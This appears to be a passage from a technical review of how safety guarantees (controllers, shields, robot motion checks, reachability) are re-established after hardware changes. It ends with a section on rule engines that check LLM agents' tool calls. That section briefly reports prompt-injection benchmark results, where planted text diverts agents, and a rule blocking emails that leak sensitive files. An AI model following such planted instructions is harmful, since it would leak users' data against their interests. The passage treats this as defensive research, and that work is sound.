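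The designer could allow for unknown effects on acceleration of, for example, up to 0.2 metres per second squared in either direction. The train would then need 89 metres instead of 71 before accelerating, even if the new hardware never arrived. The allowance would still not cover the uncoupled wagon, which could roll back into another train while the front stopped where it should.

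## Can new hardware join a running system without losing the guarantee?

A proof can reserve a place for a new device only if the designer expected that device. Factories and farms often install devices that nobody planned for, and two engineering programmes have studied how to add them to existing systems. Plug-and-play control keeps the old controller and turns the new control on gradually. IMPROV, a set of modular robot parts, comes with software that checks each short motion before the robot makes it. Researchers have since combined the ideas behind both programmes with reinforcement learning, although neither programme began with learning agents.

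### Keeping the old controller

Stoustrup (2009), in *Plug & Play Control*, describes large industrial plants as live systems because their sensors, actuators and subsystems keep changing. Most advanced methods design one controller for the whole plant, so adding even one sensor would in principle require a complete redesign. Few plants can afford that, and operators may switch off an advanced controller once its model is out of date. In one of Stoustrup's examples, a district heating network gains a pump station for a new apartment block and can become unstable unless the existing pumps adjust to the new ones.

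Bendtsen, Trangbæk and Stoustrup (2013), in *Plug-and-Play Control*, turn this into a precise problem. The extended controller must:

- use the new sensor or actuator;
- take over smoothly, without large swings;
- keep the system stable throughout the change;
- allow the operator to return to the old controller.

"Stable" has the control engineer's meaning here: the effects of a disturbance die out instead of growing.

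The old controller stays in place, and the new part connects only to its input and output. This is useful when the old controller runs on a processor that nobody can reprogram or belongs to a safety-critical interlock. It also makes the new part easy to remove.

### Measuring a device while the plant runs

The designer needs a model of the new device, but many systems cannot run without their controller while someone takes measurements. Ordinary measurements taken with the controller running are misleading. Suppose a gust of cold air lowers the temperature in a barn and the controller slows the fans. Slower fans then coincide with colder air in the data, although slowing the fans makes the barn warmer.

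In *Closed-loop System Identification with New Sensors*, Bendtsen, Trangbaek and Stoustrup add small test signals to the controller's target and commands. They use the existing model to filter the data, so the remaining signals depend on the test signals and the new dynamics but not on the controller's reactions to noise. An ordinary estimation method can then identify the new dynamics without measuring the whole plant again.

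The 2013 paper tests this in a simulated livestock barn that gains a second temperature sensor. In one run, engineers would apply 100 random steps of 250 seconds each, or about seven hours in total. The table compares the filtered method with estimating directly from the raw data.

| Size of test steps | Filtered method | Direct estimation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1, barely above the noise | Reliable after a few hundred steps | Useless at any length tested |
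| 1, acceptable for a short time | Reliable after very few steps | Needs thousands of steps |
| 10, unrealistic in a real barn | Reliable after a couple of steps | Can still fail after 30 steps |

Identifying a new actuator is riskier than identifying a new sensor, because the test signals have to move the actuator. A shield that denies actions by default would block these movements, so someone has to establish a safe range for them before there is a model of the actuator. Bendtsen and colleagues work out the sensor case and treat the actuator case as its mathematical mirror image, but they do not limit what the test signals may do to the plant.

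### Turning the new control on

Averaging the commands of an old and a new controller, the obvious way to switch gradually, can make a system unstable even if both controllers are stable. Suppose a building has two rooms. Under the old controller, room 1's next deviation from its target temperature is four times room 2's current deviation, and room 2's next deviation is zero, so any disturbance is gone after two steps. The new controller does the same with the rooms exchanged. Averaging their commands makes each room's next deviation twice the other's current one, so deviations double at every step.

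Bendtsen and colleagues avoid this with the Youla-Kučera parametrization, a method from the 1970s for describing all the linear controllers that stabilise a given linear system. The new part of the controller contains a model that predicts each sensor reading. A component called Q uses the difference between the predicted and actual readings to adjust the command. If the model is exact, it predicts the effects of Q's adjustments, so Q reacts only to outside disturbances and no feedback loop runs through it. The whole system then stays stable as long as Q itself is stable.

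The designer multiplies Q's output by a number γ, which rises from 0 to 1. The system's response to disturbances is then

T₁ + γT₂QT₃,

where T₁ is the response under the old controller, and T₂ and T₃ are fixed, stable parts of the system. At γ = 0 the old controller works exactly as before, and at γ = 1 the new design is fully active. In between, the response is a weighted average of the old and new responses. In the two-room building at γ = 0.5, a deviation of 1 degree in both rooms becomes 2 degrees in both and then disappears.

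All of this depends on how accurate the model is. Suppose a building gets a heat pump that changes the temperature by 2.5 degrees per unit of power, but the model assumes 1 degree. The other 1.5 degrees are unexplained, and Q responds to each unexplained degree with one unit of power in the opposite direction, so it reacts to its own commands. At γ = 0.5, each unexplained deviation is three-quarters the size of the previous one and the swings die out, but they grow once γ passes two-thirds. An operator who raises γ slowly may notice the swings in time to lower it again, which is a good reason for the fourth requirement.

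If the old controller is unstable when disconnected from the plant, a new controller can take over in this way only if it contains the same unstable behaviour. Otherwise the designer can only approximate the new controller.

### Tests in a barn and a heating system

Bendtsen and colleagues tried the gradual switch in a real livestock barn in northern Denmark. The controller originally ran the ventilation fans using a single sensor in the middle of the barn. Cold air leaked in at one end, where the animals avoided lying, so they added a second sensor there. As γ rose, the controller slowed the fans and brought the temperature at the new sensor to the target.

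The fans could not hold both the cold end and the middle of the barn at the target temperature. In the simple model used, slowing the fans enough to warm the cold end by 1 degree also warms the middle by about 0.8 degrees. Slower fans also remove less ammonia. The stability guarantee covers neither side effect, so it would still hold if the middle became too hot or the air unhealthy.

The other test used a laboratory model of a district heating system, with a target pressure difference of 0.1 bar in two branches. At first, the controller could adjust one pump and read two pressures. Adding two sensors to correct its readings made almost no difference. The researchers then let the controller adjust a second pump, which had previously run at constant speed, and raised γ from 0 to 1 over 100 seconds. The system remained stable and held the pressures much closer to the target, especially in the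 second branch.

The old controller in this test was unstable by itself, so the researchers had to use an approximation of the new design. The second pump was also easy to add because it was already part of the system and its constant speed was a true neutral setting. The model came from earlier measurements without a controller, so the experiment tested the switch but not the identification of a new actuator in a running plant.

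### Adding a subsystem without breaking limits

A stable system can still be unsafe. In the two-room building, both controllers are stable, but either can turn a 1-degree deviation into a 4-degree one before it disappears. If the rooms must stay within 3 degrees of the target, neither controller is acceptable. If both controllers did keep such a limit, a blend of them at a fixed γ would keep it too, because the formula makes the blend's response an average of theirs. This reasoning does not cover the time while γ is changing, and the method does not check whether either controller keeps the limit.

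In *Plug-and-Play Decentralized Model Predictive Control*, Riverso, Farina and Ferrari-Trecate (2013) divide a linear system into subsystems, each with its own controller, and prove that the whole system is stable and stays within its limits. At every step, each controller plans several steps ahead and applies the first command. It treats the influence of neighbouring subsystems as a disturbance, whose maximum size follows from the neighbours' limits, and plans within narrower limits to leave room for it.

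When a new subsystem asks to join, a program designs a controller for it and redesigns the controllers of the subsystems it influences. If any of these designs fails, the program refuses the newcomer. Suppose a subsystem must stay within 1 unit of its target, its controller halves any deviation at each step, and each neighbour can push it by up to 0.2 units per step. One neighbour's pushes add up to at most

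0.2 + 0.1 + 0.05 + … = 0.4.

Two neighbours can cause a deviation of 0.8, which is acceptable, but three can cause 1.2, which is too much. A third neighbour could join only if the subsystem had a faster controller. A controller that reduces each deviation to a fifth would keep the total below 0.75, provided the actuators were strong enough. The test can reject a neighbour that could join safely, because it assumes the worst behaviour from all neighbours at once.

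In a simulated power network with four areas, a fifth area joined and connected to two of them. Only the new area and those two needed new controllers. The network performed about as well as one with a single central controller.

In the basic version, removing a subsystem needs no redesign, because its neighbours lose a source of disturbance. But in the power network, disconnecting area 4 also changed how its neighbours, areas 3 and 5, behaved, so they needed new controllers. The program would have rejected the removal if it could not have designed them. Stoustrup similarly proposes that software identify a plant's "survivability set", the smallest set of sensors and actuators with which the plant can operate safely.

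Riverso and colleagues treat adding and removing subsystems as off-line operations, so their proof does not cover the moment of connection. The proof applies only if each controller can find a plan within its limits from the current state. A new neighbour narrows those limits, so a state that was acceptable before the connection may not be afterwards. Someone therefore has to check the state before connecting the subsystem, just as a recomputed shield requires the system to be inside the new winning region.

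### Robots that check every motion

Modular robots change more drastically than a barn or a power network. Engineers can assemble the same parts into arms with different lengths, weights and joints, and proving each arm safe separately would be impractical. *Effortless creation of safe robots from modules through self-programming and self-verification* (Althoff, Giusti and colleagues, 2019) presents IMPROV as a solution.

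Each module stores a description of its own shape, mass and joints. After assembly, a central computer reads these descriptions, builds a model of the whole robot and generates a controller. In experiments, the robots performed equally well after engineers rearranged the modules.

The safety rule is that the robot must have stopped before any person can touch it. A person may still walk into a robot that is standing still. The software enforces the rule by checking one short motion at a time:

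1. The robot starts at rest, so it is safe.
2. Before each time step, the software plans a short motion and a full stop that would follow it.
3. It calculates everywhere that people nearby could be until the end of that stop.
4. If the robot's path stays clear of all these places, the robot makes the short motion, and the stop that follows is already verified.
5. If the path is not clear, or the check takes too long, the robot carries out the stop verified in the previous step.

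The proof is by induction. The robot begins in a safe state, and each step either takes it to a point where it has a verified stop or carries out the stop already verified. Because stopping is the default, the robot stays safe even if the computer that plans new motions fails. The robot does not have to complete every stop, because the software keeps looking for a verified motion that would let it resume its task.

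Suppose a person's hand is 0.8 metres from the robot's path, and the robot needs 0.3 seconds to complete a motion and stop. At the assumed top speed of 2 metres a second, the hand can move 0.6 metres in that time, so the robot may proceed. If engineers fit a heavier link and the same motion and stop take 0.5 seconds, the hand can move 1 metre, and the check fails. The same proof covers both versions of the robot because it works with whatever model the software has built. It resembles a proof written in advance for a family of machines, except that the software only looks for a safe stop from the robot's current motion and doesn't have to compute a full winning region.

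This is also why Althoff and colleagues think a certification agency would need to approve the verification software only once, instead of approving each new robot. They suggest proving the software correct with a theorem prover.

Checking each motion can also make a robot more productive. In a user study, 30 people assembled a jigsaw puzzle whose pieces lay in the robot's workspace. Some worked with a robot that checked each motion, and others with one that stopped whenever a person entered a fixed zone. The motion checks reduced the robot's idle time by 36 per cent and did not affect how quickly people finished the puzzle. The study measured efficiency, not accidents, and the researchers did not rearrange the robot's modules between trials.

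### What the motion check trusts

The check relies on the data in each module. If a heavy link's description gives too low a weight, the planned stop may require more braking than the motors can deliver. In the example above, the software might still calculate that the robot will stop within 0.3 seconds when it needs 0.5. A hand 0.8 metres away could then reach the robot while it was still moving.

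The guarantee also depends on assumed limits on human movement. Althoff and colleagues compared their predictions with a public database of recorded movements, and the predictions covered every movement they tested. They excluded sports, dance and acrobatics, which factories forbid, and did not consider children. When they halved the assumed top speed and acceleration, some recorded movements went beyond the predictions, which suggests that the original limits were not overly cautious.

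The robot also needs sensors that locate people to within a known error. If a replacement sensor has a larger error, the check needs a larger margin, as it does with the water tank's gauge.

Finally, the argument depends on the assumption that a stopped robot is harmless. This is reasonable for a bare arm, but a new module might be a spinning blade or a hot tool, which can injure someone while the arm is still. The rule would then need a different safe state, with the arm stopped and the tool off or cool, and the predicted stop would have to include the time the tool takes to reach that state.

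IMPROV does not let a module join a moving robot. The robot's stop was verified for the old arrangement of modules, so adding a part during a motion would invalidate it. Restarting from rest solves this because the safety proof is an induction that begins with the robot at rest, but an aircraft or a filling water tank can't pause in the same way.

### Putting a learning agent in control

In plug-and-play control, a learning agent could choose Q. *React to Surprises* (Barbara, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does this for systems with fixed hardware. Its Q is a type of neural network that is stable whatever its weights are, so the learning algorithm can change the weights without a separate stability check. *MAD* (2025) also separates learning from stability, by restricting the learner to policies built from stable components.

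To use this method with a new actuator, the agent would need a controller that already stabilises the extended system and a model that predicts that system's readings. Someone would therefore have to identify the actuator's dynamics first. The agent could then start with Q at zero, so that only the old controller determines its actions.

The method has limits even with fixed hardware. Barbara and colleagues show that the strongest form of their stability guarantee can fail when a nonlinear system has unknown disturbances and sensors that measure only part of its state. A weaker form still bounds the effects of those disturbances, but the effects can be large enough to overflow a tank. The designer could add a safety filter after Q, but the filter would change the commands that the stability proof relies on, so the proof would have to include it.

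Riverso and colleagues do not discuss learning, but their method suggests another way to add a learning agent. A subsystem's neighbours only need it to stay within its own limits, however it chooses its commands. A learning agent could therefore run a new subsystem behind a shield that enforces those limits, and the neighbours would still stay within theirs. The proof that the whole network settles at its target would no longer apply, because it assumes a predictive controller in every subsystem.

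IMPROV's motion check has come closest to being used with a learning agent. In *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, Thumm and Althoff (2022) trained an agent to control a six-joint arm built from these modules. The agent chose a new target position for the joints every 200 milliseconds, and the safety software checked the motion every 4 milliseconds. As with a shield, the proof holds for any learner, so the agent could even try random actions.

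The tests used a simulation with recorded human movements. When the arm had to reach random positions, an agent without the check had a dangerous collision in about 20 per cent of episodes, while the checked agent had none. Both reached the target about 65 per cent of the time. In about 10 per cent of the checked agent's episodes, the simulated person walked into the stationary arm, which the rule permits.

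In a harder task, a person blocked the shortest route to the target. The unchecked agent collided in almost every episode during the first half of training and never learned to reach the target. The checked agent learned to go around the person, again without a dangerous collision.

*Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) extends the check to other kinds of robot that can always reach a permanently safe state, such as a full stop. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) relies on the same induction.

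Thumm and Althoff did not change the modules during training. If engineers added a seventh joint, the software could build a new model and check the new motions, but the agent's policy would still produce targets for only six joints. The policy would need an output for the seventh joint and more training. The motion check would protect people nearby during that training, but it would not stop the agent from dropping an object or damaging the robot.

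A designer can avoid retraining the whole policy by giving each module its own. Mishra, Santra and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Modal Decentralized Reinforcement Learning for Modular Reconfigurable Lunar Robots*, trained separate policies for wheels and limbs, which then worked in combinations that had not occurred in training. In simulation, the wheel policy succeeded in 99.6 per cent of cases and the limb policy reached its target in 84.6 per cent. These success rates do not prove safety, but a designer could in principle add a check on the combined motion.

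Newer systems accept devices that their designers have never seen. *Recompositional Robotics* (Swanbeck, Salfity et al., 2026) describes a four-legged robot that received new equipment twice during a disaster exercise at a nuclear reactor site. The changes took 2 minutes 16 seconds and 3 minutes 19 seconds, without a restart or a software developer. The equipment came with its own drivers and software, which specified how to use it. IMPROV's check would apply only if the equipment also came with a correct description of its shape, its weight and any danger it poses when the robot stands still.

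## What has to be proved again after an unforeseen change, and at what cost?

IMPROV can accept a heavier arm without a new proof because its software looks for a safe stop before every motion. Most shields and safety filters instead rely on a precomputed region of safe states. An unforeseen change may invalidate only part of that computation, so engineers can save time if they know which part. They also have to switch to the new shield without leaving the machine unprotected during the switch.

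### A procedure

The results so far suggest the following steps:

1. Hold any new actuator at its neutral setting, and block every command that the old shield does not list.
2. Describe the physical change, including weight, delays and leaks as well as the list of commands.
3. Identify the premises that the change affects.
4. Find new limits for those premises from design data or tests.
5. Recompute the safe region and the permitted commands.
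6. Switch to the new shield once the machine is in a state that the new shield can keep safe.
7. Watch for behaviour that the new model excludes, and treat it as a fault.

Holding the hardware at neutral gains time only if that hardware was newly added. If an actuator has failed, the old shield's assumptions may already be false, so the machine should first stop, if it still can and if standing still is safe.

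The table covers the third step, and its entries follow from the results in the earlier sections. "Yes" means someone has to prove the premise again.

| Change | Effects of old actions | Effects of new and combined actions | Meaning of labels | Disturbance bounds | Fallback actions | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New actuator, held at neutral | If it adds weight | No | No | If it leaks | If it adds weight | No |
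| New actuator, in use | If it adds weight | Yes | If the shield must track its setting | If anyone else can operate it | Yes | Yes |
| Actuator removed | If weight or balance changes | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Actuator weak or stuck | Yes | No | No | If the fault varies | Yes | If it responds more slowly |
| Actuator out of control | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Actuator replaced | Yes | Yes | No | If its strength varies | Yes | Yes |
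| New sensor, read only by the policy | If it adds weight | No | If labels come from learned perception | If it disturbs what it measures | If the fallback reads it | No |
| New sensor, read by the shield | If it adds weight | No | Yes | If it disturbs what it measures | If the fallback reads it | Yes |
| Sensor replaced | If weight changes | No | Yes | If it disturbs what it measures | Yes | Yes |

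Many entries depend on side effects such as weight, which do not appear in the software's list of commands. An engineer who compares only the old and new lists will miss these effects.

### A cart with a weaker brake

Suppose a cart is moving towards a line it must not cross. Its speed is a whole number of metres per second, up to 4. Once a second, the agent raises the speed by 1, keeps it the same or brakes, and the cart then travels at the new speed for a second. Braking can lower the speed by 2 metres per second each time. If the agent brakes twice from a speed of 4, the cart travels 2 metres and then stops.

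Engineers now replace the brake with one that recovers energy but slows the cart by only 1 metre a second each time it is applied. From a speed of 4 metres a second, the cart travels 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 metres before it stops.

| Speed (m/s) | Distance needed, old brake | Distance needed, new brake |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 m | 6 m |
| 3 | 1 m | 3 m |
| 2 | 0 m | 1 m |
| 1 | 0 m | 0 m |

The brake is a replaced actuator, so the engineers have to check the effect of braking, the fallback (which is also braking) and the timing. The distance and speed sensors are the same, so the labels keep their meaning. If tests show that the new brake weighs the same as the old one, acts within the same second and always reduces speed by at least 1 metre a second, the new distances in the table define the new safe region.

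If the engineers kept the old shield, it would let the cart speed up from 3 to 4 with 8 metres left. After one second the cart would have 4 metres left, and it would overrun the line by 2 metres. The new shield allows this command only with at least 10 metres left.

Whether a change is safe also depends on when it happens. Suppose the cart carries both brakes for a while and an operator can switch between them. At a speed of 4 with 4 metres left, the cart is safe with the old brake but not with the new one. The old shield should first brake fully, which brings the cart to a speed of 2 with 2 metres left. The new brake needs only 1 metre to stop the cart from that speed, so the operator can then switch.

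### Handing over to the new shield

Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025) call this the safe handover problem in *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*. Their robot discovers obstacles as it moves, so its safety rule keeps changing. Each shield treats everything beyond the robot's sensor range as unsafe, so it can keep the robot inside the visible area indefinitely. The robot keeps its current shield until the program finds a new one that covers its present state. Corsi and colleagues prove that the robot stays safe and always has a permitted action.

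The same rule works after engineers add an actuator and hold it at neutral, but not after a failure that invalidates the old shield. If the current state is outside the new region, there is no safety guarantee to transfer. For these states, Könighofer and colleagues suggest a fallback such as braking, landing or allowing only the safest available action.

A shield may also have memory. The water tank's shield, for example, has to track how long the valve has been open or closed. Suppose the valve opened one second ago at 93 litres, and the level is now 95. The valve must stay open for two more seconds, which could raise the level to 99. If the new shield's timer starts at zero, the shield calculates three more seconds of inflow and a level of 101, so it treats a safe state as unrecoverable. If the timer starts at three seconds, the shield may let the agent close the valve too early and break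 the rule that limits wear.

Zudaire, Nahabedian and Uchitel (2021), in *Assured Mission Adaptation of UAVs*, include this translation in the proof. They replace a drone's controller in flight, sometimes together with software for new sensors or actuators. A function f sets the new controller's memory from the old controller's, and a function g translates the old model's state into the new model's. In their terms, the switching condition for a shield is

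(g(s), f(m)) ∈ W_new,

where s is the present state, m is the old shield's memory and W_new is the new winning region.

The drone keeps flying while a computer on the ground works out the new controller, so nobody knows where the drone will be when the computation ends. The program therefore computes a transition for every state the old mission can reach. In one example, a new rule forbids the drone from carrying three packages at once when it already has two on board and is about to collect a third. The new controller follows the old rules until the drone has dropped off the first two packages, then switches to the new rules.

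In another example, the drone needs new software to grip a differently shaped package. It can load the software only at places that appear in both the old and new maps, because g is not defined anywhere else.

Normally the old rules apply until the new ones start. This is impossible if no state satisfies both sets of rules, as when a no-fly zone moves from one half of the map to the other. Someone then has to write a separate rule for the transition. In the paper's example, the drone must stay in two specified cells until the new rules apply.

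### What a new shield costs to compute

Each state of a safety game combines a state of the rule's automaton with a state of the model, so the number of game states can be as large as the number of automaton states times the number of model states. According to Könighofer and colleagues, searching the game's graph for dangerous states takes time proportional to the graph's size.

That graph grows quickly with the number of actuators. The tank's 602 states roughly match 100 water levels times six valve conditions (open or closed, for one, two or at least three seconds). Each further valve of this kind multiplies the number of states by six and the number of commands by two. With five valves, the graph has about 780,000 states with 32 commands each, which is about 20,000 times as many state-command pairs as with one valve.

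Könighofer and colleagues report that the best methods handle models with billions of states, but they expect some real applications to need far more. TempestPy, Pranger and Könighofer's library, stores every state separately, which limits it to small models. It writes the model automatically for its own grid worlds, and a few lines of Python then produce a shield. For other machines, someone has to write the model, which Pranger and Könighofer describe as the main remaining requirement. When a small machine's hardware changes, correcting the model will probably take longer than computing the shield.

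Several recent methods reduce the computation:

- *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) splits a model into smaller ones and computes their shields in parallel.
- *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (2026) compares three methods with a time limit of 60 seconds. Two optimised methods were much faster than the basic one, and an iterative method was the faster of the two when it could discard many states early.
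- *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) can construct a shield while the agent runs. Even with episodes of 200 steps, each query took less than 4 milliseconds on average.
- *Learning-based Symbolic Abstractions for Nonlinear Control Systems* (2020) learns its model from data and updates a transition only when new data have reduced its uncertainty enough.

Corsi and colleagues prepare for many combinations of safety rules by computing one shield for each rule in advance. Ten rules can form 1,024 combinations but need only ten precomputed shields. When several rules apply, the program permits only the commands that all their shields permit. This can leave a state with no permitted command, so the program then runs the usual backward computation on what remains. The preparation took minutes, and each update took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds. Recomputing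 the shield from scratch took up to five times as long as an update.

The prepared shields help if new hardware brings a new rule, such as keeping a gripper out of a certain area, but they do not help with a new motor, because they all assume the same motion.

Continuous systems need more computation. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability uses a grid with N points for each of D state variables, or Nᴰ points in total. Herbert, Choi and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Learning of Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Systems using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, consider a quadcopter with ten state variables and 50 points for each, which would give a grid of almost 10¹⁷ points. At their estimate of a thousandth of a second per point, the computation would take about three million years.

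Splitting the quadcopter's model into three parts, two with four variables each and one with two, makes the computation feasible. This works because the parts do not affect each other while the quadcopter stays nearly level. A new actuator could end that separation. For example, a thruster that pushes diagonally would link the two larger parts. An exact computation might then need a grid over all eight of their variables, with about 39 trillion points.

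### Starting from the old solution

After a change, the program can start from the old value function instead of starting again from nothing. Herbert and colleagues call this warm starting in their 2019 paper. The standard computation starts with l(x), the distance to the failure set, and revises the value at every grid point until the values settle. A warm start replaces l with another function k, usually the old value function. The paper proves two theorems about the result:

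- Whatever k is, the final values are never higher than the true ones. The final unsafe tube therefore contains every unsafe state, though it may also contain safe ones.
- If k is at least as high as the true value function everywhere, the final result is exact.

When an actuator is lost or weakened, the old value function is at least as high as the new one, so the computation ends with the exact answer. Until then, the computed values may be too high, and a filter that used them could treat unsafe states as safe.

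When the agent gains an actuator with a neutral setting, the true values can only rise or stay the same, so the old function never overestimates them. As the function is recomputed, its values stay between the old and the true ones. A filter can therefore use them at any time, but the final result may be more cautious than necessary.

The cart shows both effects. At a speed of 4, the standard computation for the weaker brake gives a required distance of 0, 3, 5 and finally 6 metres. Starting from the old brake's answer gives 2, 4, 5 and 6, so the warm start saves no rounds in this small example. A shield that used the warm-start result after one round would accept a speed of 4 with 4 metres left, and the cart would overrun by 2 metres. If the engineers put the stronger brake back, the required distance falls from 6 metres to 3 and then 2, and all three values are safe.

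*Mode-Target Games* (2015) describes a corresponding shortcut for finite models, in which the search for the largest safe set can start from any set known to contain it. After a loss, the old safe set contains the new one, so the search can start there. After a gain, the program can start from the old safe set and add each state from which some command is sure to lead into the set found so far. This may miss states that are safe for a new reason. For example, suppose a cart can't climb back from a slope, but a new clamp can hold it there. The slope is now safe, but the program never adds it because no command leads from it to the old safe set.

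Herbert and colleagues found that such cases were rare in practice. Their computation became stuck when they started it from an unrealistic function that marked every state as unsafe, but almost all other starting functions led to the exact answer. They measured the time for a simple vehicle whose control sets its acceleration (a double integrator) and for the ten-variable quadcopter:

| Change | Guaranteed result | Standard | Warm start |
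|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle: weaker control | Exact | 6.5 s | 6.0 s |
| Vehicle: stronger control | Conservative | 6.8 s | 6.1 s |
| Vehicle: larger disturbance | Exact | 21.4 s | 7.7 s |
| Vehicle: smaller disturbance | Conservative | 6.0 s | 11.7 s |
| Vehicle: larger failure set | Exact | 6.4 s | 6.0 s |
| Vehicle: smaller failure set | Conservative | 6.0 s | 9.3 s |
| Quadcopter: heavier, more wind | Exact | 3.7 h | 2.8 h |
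| Quadcopter: lighter, less wind | Conservative | 0.68 h | 0.67 h |

The paper reports that the warm start was 1.6 times faster overall than the standard method, which is close to the average for the four changes with an exact guarantee. The average over all eight changes is about 1.2, and the warm start was slower in two of them. The gain was only about 10 per cent when control became weaker or stronger, the closest match to losing or adding an actuator.

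The 2021 method saves much more time by also using a coarse grid first. When the limits on the wind changed, the standard update of the split quadcopter model took 3.1 hours. A warm start reduced this to 22 minutes, and adding the coarse grid reduced it to 2 minutes. In a full simulation, updates averaged about three and a half minutes.

To protect a quadcopter during those minutes, Herbert, Choi and colleagues keep it in a smaller part of the old safe region, where the old assumptions about the wind still hold. After a motor failure, the remaining motors may be unable to keep the quadcopter in any part of that region.

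An actuator with a state of its own, such as an arm's extension or a motor's actual output, adds a dimension to the grid. The old value function does not cover the new variable, so the program needs a new starting function. Starting from the distance l always gives an exact result, because the smallest distance during a run can't exceed the distance at its start.

The old function can still help if, for example, an existing motor has become slow, so that its actual output is now a separate variable. An instant motor could produce every motion that a slow one can, so the true values are no higher than the old ones. The program can therefore start by copying the old value to every possible output of the motor and still reach the exact answer. Until it does, the values may be too optimistic, as they may be after a loss.

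### Refining a barrier function in use

Tonkens and Herbert (2022), in *Refining Control Barrier Functions through Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, apply warm starting to control barrier functions. Their program starts from an existing barrier function, even an invalid one, and improves it with reachability calculations. If B is the current function, B′ the next one and B* the exact result, then at every state

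B′(x) ≤ max(B*(x), B(x)).

Each round therefore adds only safe states to those already counted as safe, and the final function is a valid barrier.

Tonkens and Herbert conclude that a robot can use the function while the program is still improving it. If the old barrier is still valid, as it is after adding an actuator with a neutral setting, the robot stays safe throughout. If losing an actuator has made the barrier invalid, each round of improvement is at least as safe as the one before, but an unfinished function guarantees safety only for a limited time ahead.

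One simulation tests a cruise control that keeps a car at a safe distance from a slower car. The original barrier was too cautious because it ignored friction, which helps a car brake. The refined version let the car keep its desired speed for longer. The program's intermediate results were safe when it started from the original barrier, but not when it started from the distance function.

In another simulation, a hand-made barrier let a small drone crash in one task and kept it from reaching a safe target in another. Refining the barrier fixed both problems. Refinement can also help with inputs that act indirectly: a refined barrier could constrain a car's steering even though the original barrier depended only on the car's position.

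The calculation uses a grid, so it has the usual limit of about six state variables. Tonkens and Herbert mention changes in control strength or wind as possible uses, but leave tests on real robots to future work.

### Updating the model from new data

All of these methods need correct limits for the changed machine. Lützow, Urbano and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems*, show how to update them from measurements. Their model predicts a range of possible behaviour instead of a single course. A program makes its uncertainty set W just large enough for the model's predictions to cover every test run. If the runs are representative, the expected probability that the model also covers a new run is at least

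1 − p / (n + 1),

where p is the number of fitted parameters and n is the number of test runs.

After a change, the program fits a new set W′ to new test runs, with the condition that W′ must contain λW. The factor λ lies between 0 and 1 and expresses how far the engineer trusts the old data:

- If the system has not changed, λ is 1, and new data can only enlarge the set.
- If the system has changed, λ is below 1, and the set can also shrink gradually.
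- If the system has changed so much that the old data are irrelevant, λ is 0, and the program uses only new data.

Before any new data exist, the engineer can only enlarge W by a margin based on judgement, which Lützow and colleagues say gives no statistical guarantee. If λ is too high, the model is more conservative than necessary. Setting it too low is more dangerous when there are few new runs, because the set may then fit little beyond those runs.

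One test of the update used a real car brake after the gain of its pressure controller was doubled. For part of the first half-second, the brake built up pressure faster than the old model predicted. Because there was only one new test run, λ was set to 0.99. The update raised two of the six limits, one from 1.30 to 1.71 and the other from 0.27 to 0.73, and the model then covered the whole run.

One run is not nearly enough for a guarantee. With six parameters, even the six runs used for the original model give a minimum of only 14 per cent. Reaching 99 per cent would take 599 runs, and after a change those runs would have to come from the changed system. Lützow and colleagues acknowledge that a useful guarantee needs considerably more tests than they ran.

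Engineers may not have to repeat all these tests for the whole machine. Lützow and colleagues prove that if each component's model covers that component's behaviour, the combined model covers the whole system, whether the components are connected in series, in parallel or in a feedback loop. For example, if engineers replace a brake's hydraulic unit, they can fit a new model for that unit and keep the one for the brake disc.

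The old data for the disc remain valid only if the disc still works under similar conditions. If a stronger hydraulic unit pressed the pads harder than in any earlier test, the disc would need new tests even though nobody had replaced it.

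## Do the same answers hold for software agents that are given new tools?

Software agents can gain and lose actions without a change in hardware. An agent built on a language model acts by calling tools, which are named functions that take arguments, such as one that sends an email or transfers money. The tools form its action space, and the results they return are part of its observation space. Some tools now control physical devices. In 2026 Anthropic, an AI company, opened a preview of a standard that lets agents operate microscopes, liquid handlers and robotic arms.

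Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting them to tool servers. According to its documentation, a server can announce that its list of tools has changed, and the agent's software then fetches the new list while running. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) compared successive versions of 515 servers and found that developers had added, removed, replaced and redescribed tools. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) examined 1,723 applications and found that only 37.2 per cent required human approval before a tool ran.

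### Checking each call against rules

Several systems from 2026 check every tool call against explicit rules before it runs. Like shields, these rule engines sit between the agent and its environment, and their guarantees do not depend on how the agent chooses its calls.

In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) write rules in Datalog, a logic language for querying databases. One rule blocks an email to an outside recipient if the email depends on both an untrusted document and a sensitive file. The engine records which messages and results may have influenced each call, so it can allow the same email if the email depends only on public information.

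The paper guarantees that a call denied by the rules never runs, provided that every relevant call passes through the engine and the recorded facts are correct. It does not guarantee that the rules are good, so an unsafe call that they permit will still run.

In the AgentDojo benchmark, text is planted to divert agents from their tasks. The engine reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 14.1 per cent to 0.9 per cent, but it also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that agents completed from 83.7 per cent to 62.5 per cent.

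*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) starts from a policy in plain English. A language model turns each clause into candidate rules, and a program checks whether those rules can work. The program repaired or rejected 37 per cent of the candidates for an airline and 13 per cent for a retailer. One candidate blocked every tool, including the two that identify customers, until the agent had identified the customer.

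In simulated customer service, the finished rules cut the share of state-changing calls that broke the policy from 66.3 to 2.6 per cent for the airline and from 30.8 to 6.9 per cent for the retailer. The airline agent made fewer state-changing calls, 116 instead of 353, but it succeeded more consistently when it repeated the same tasks.

A rule can pass the program's checks, which show that it can operate, and still fail to express the policy. In a test with a telephone company's policy, one clause required agents to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment. The resulting rule instead banned payment requests while a bill was overdue. Yu and colleagues caught the error by replaying recorded conversations and finding that the rule would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests made in successful runs.

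### When the list of tools changes

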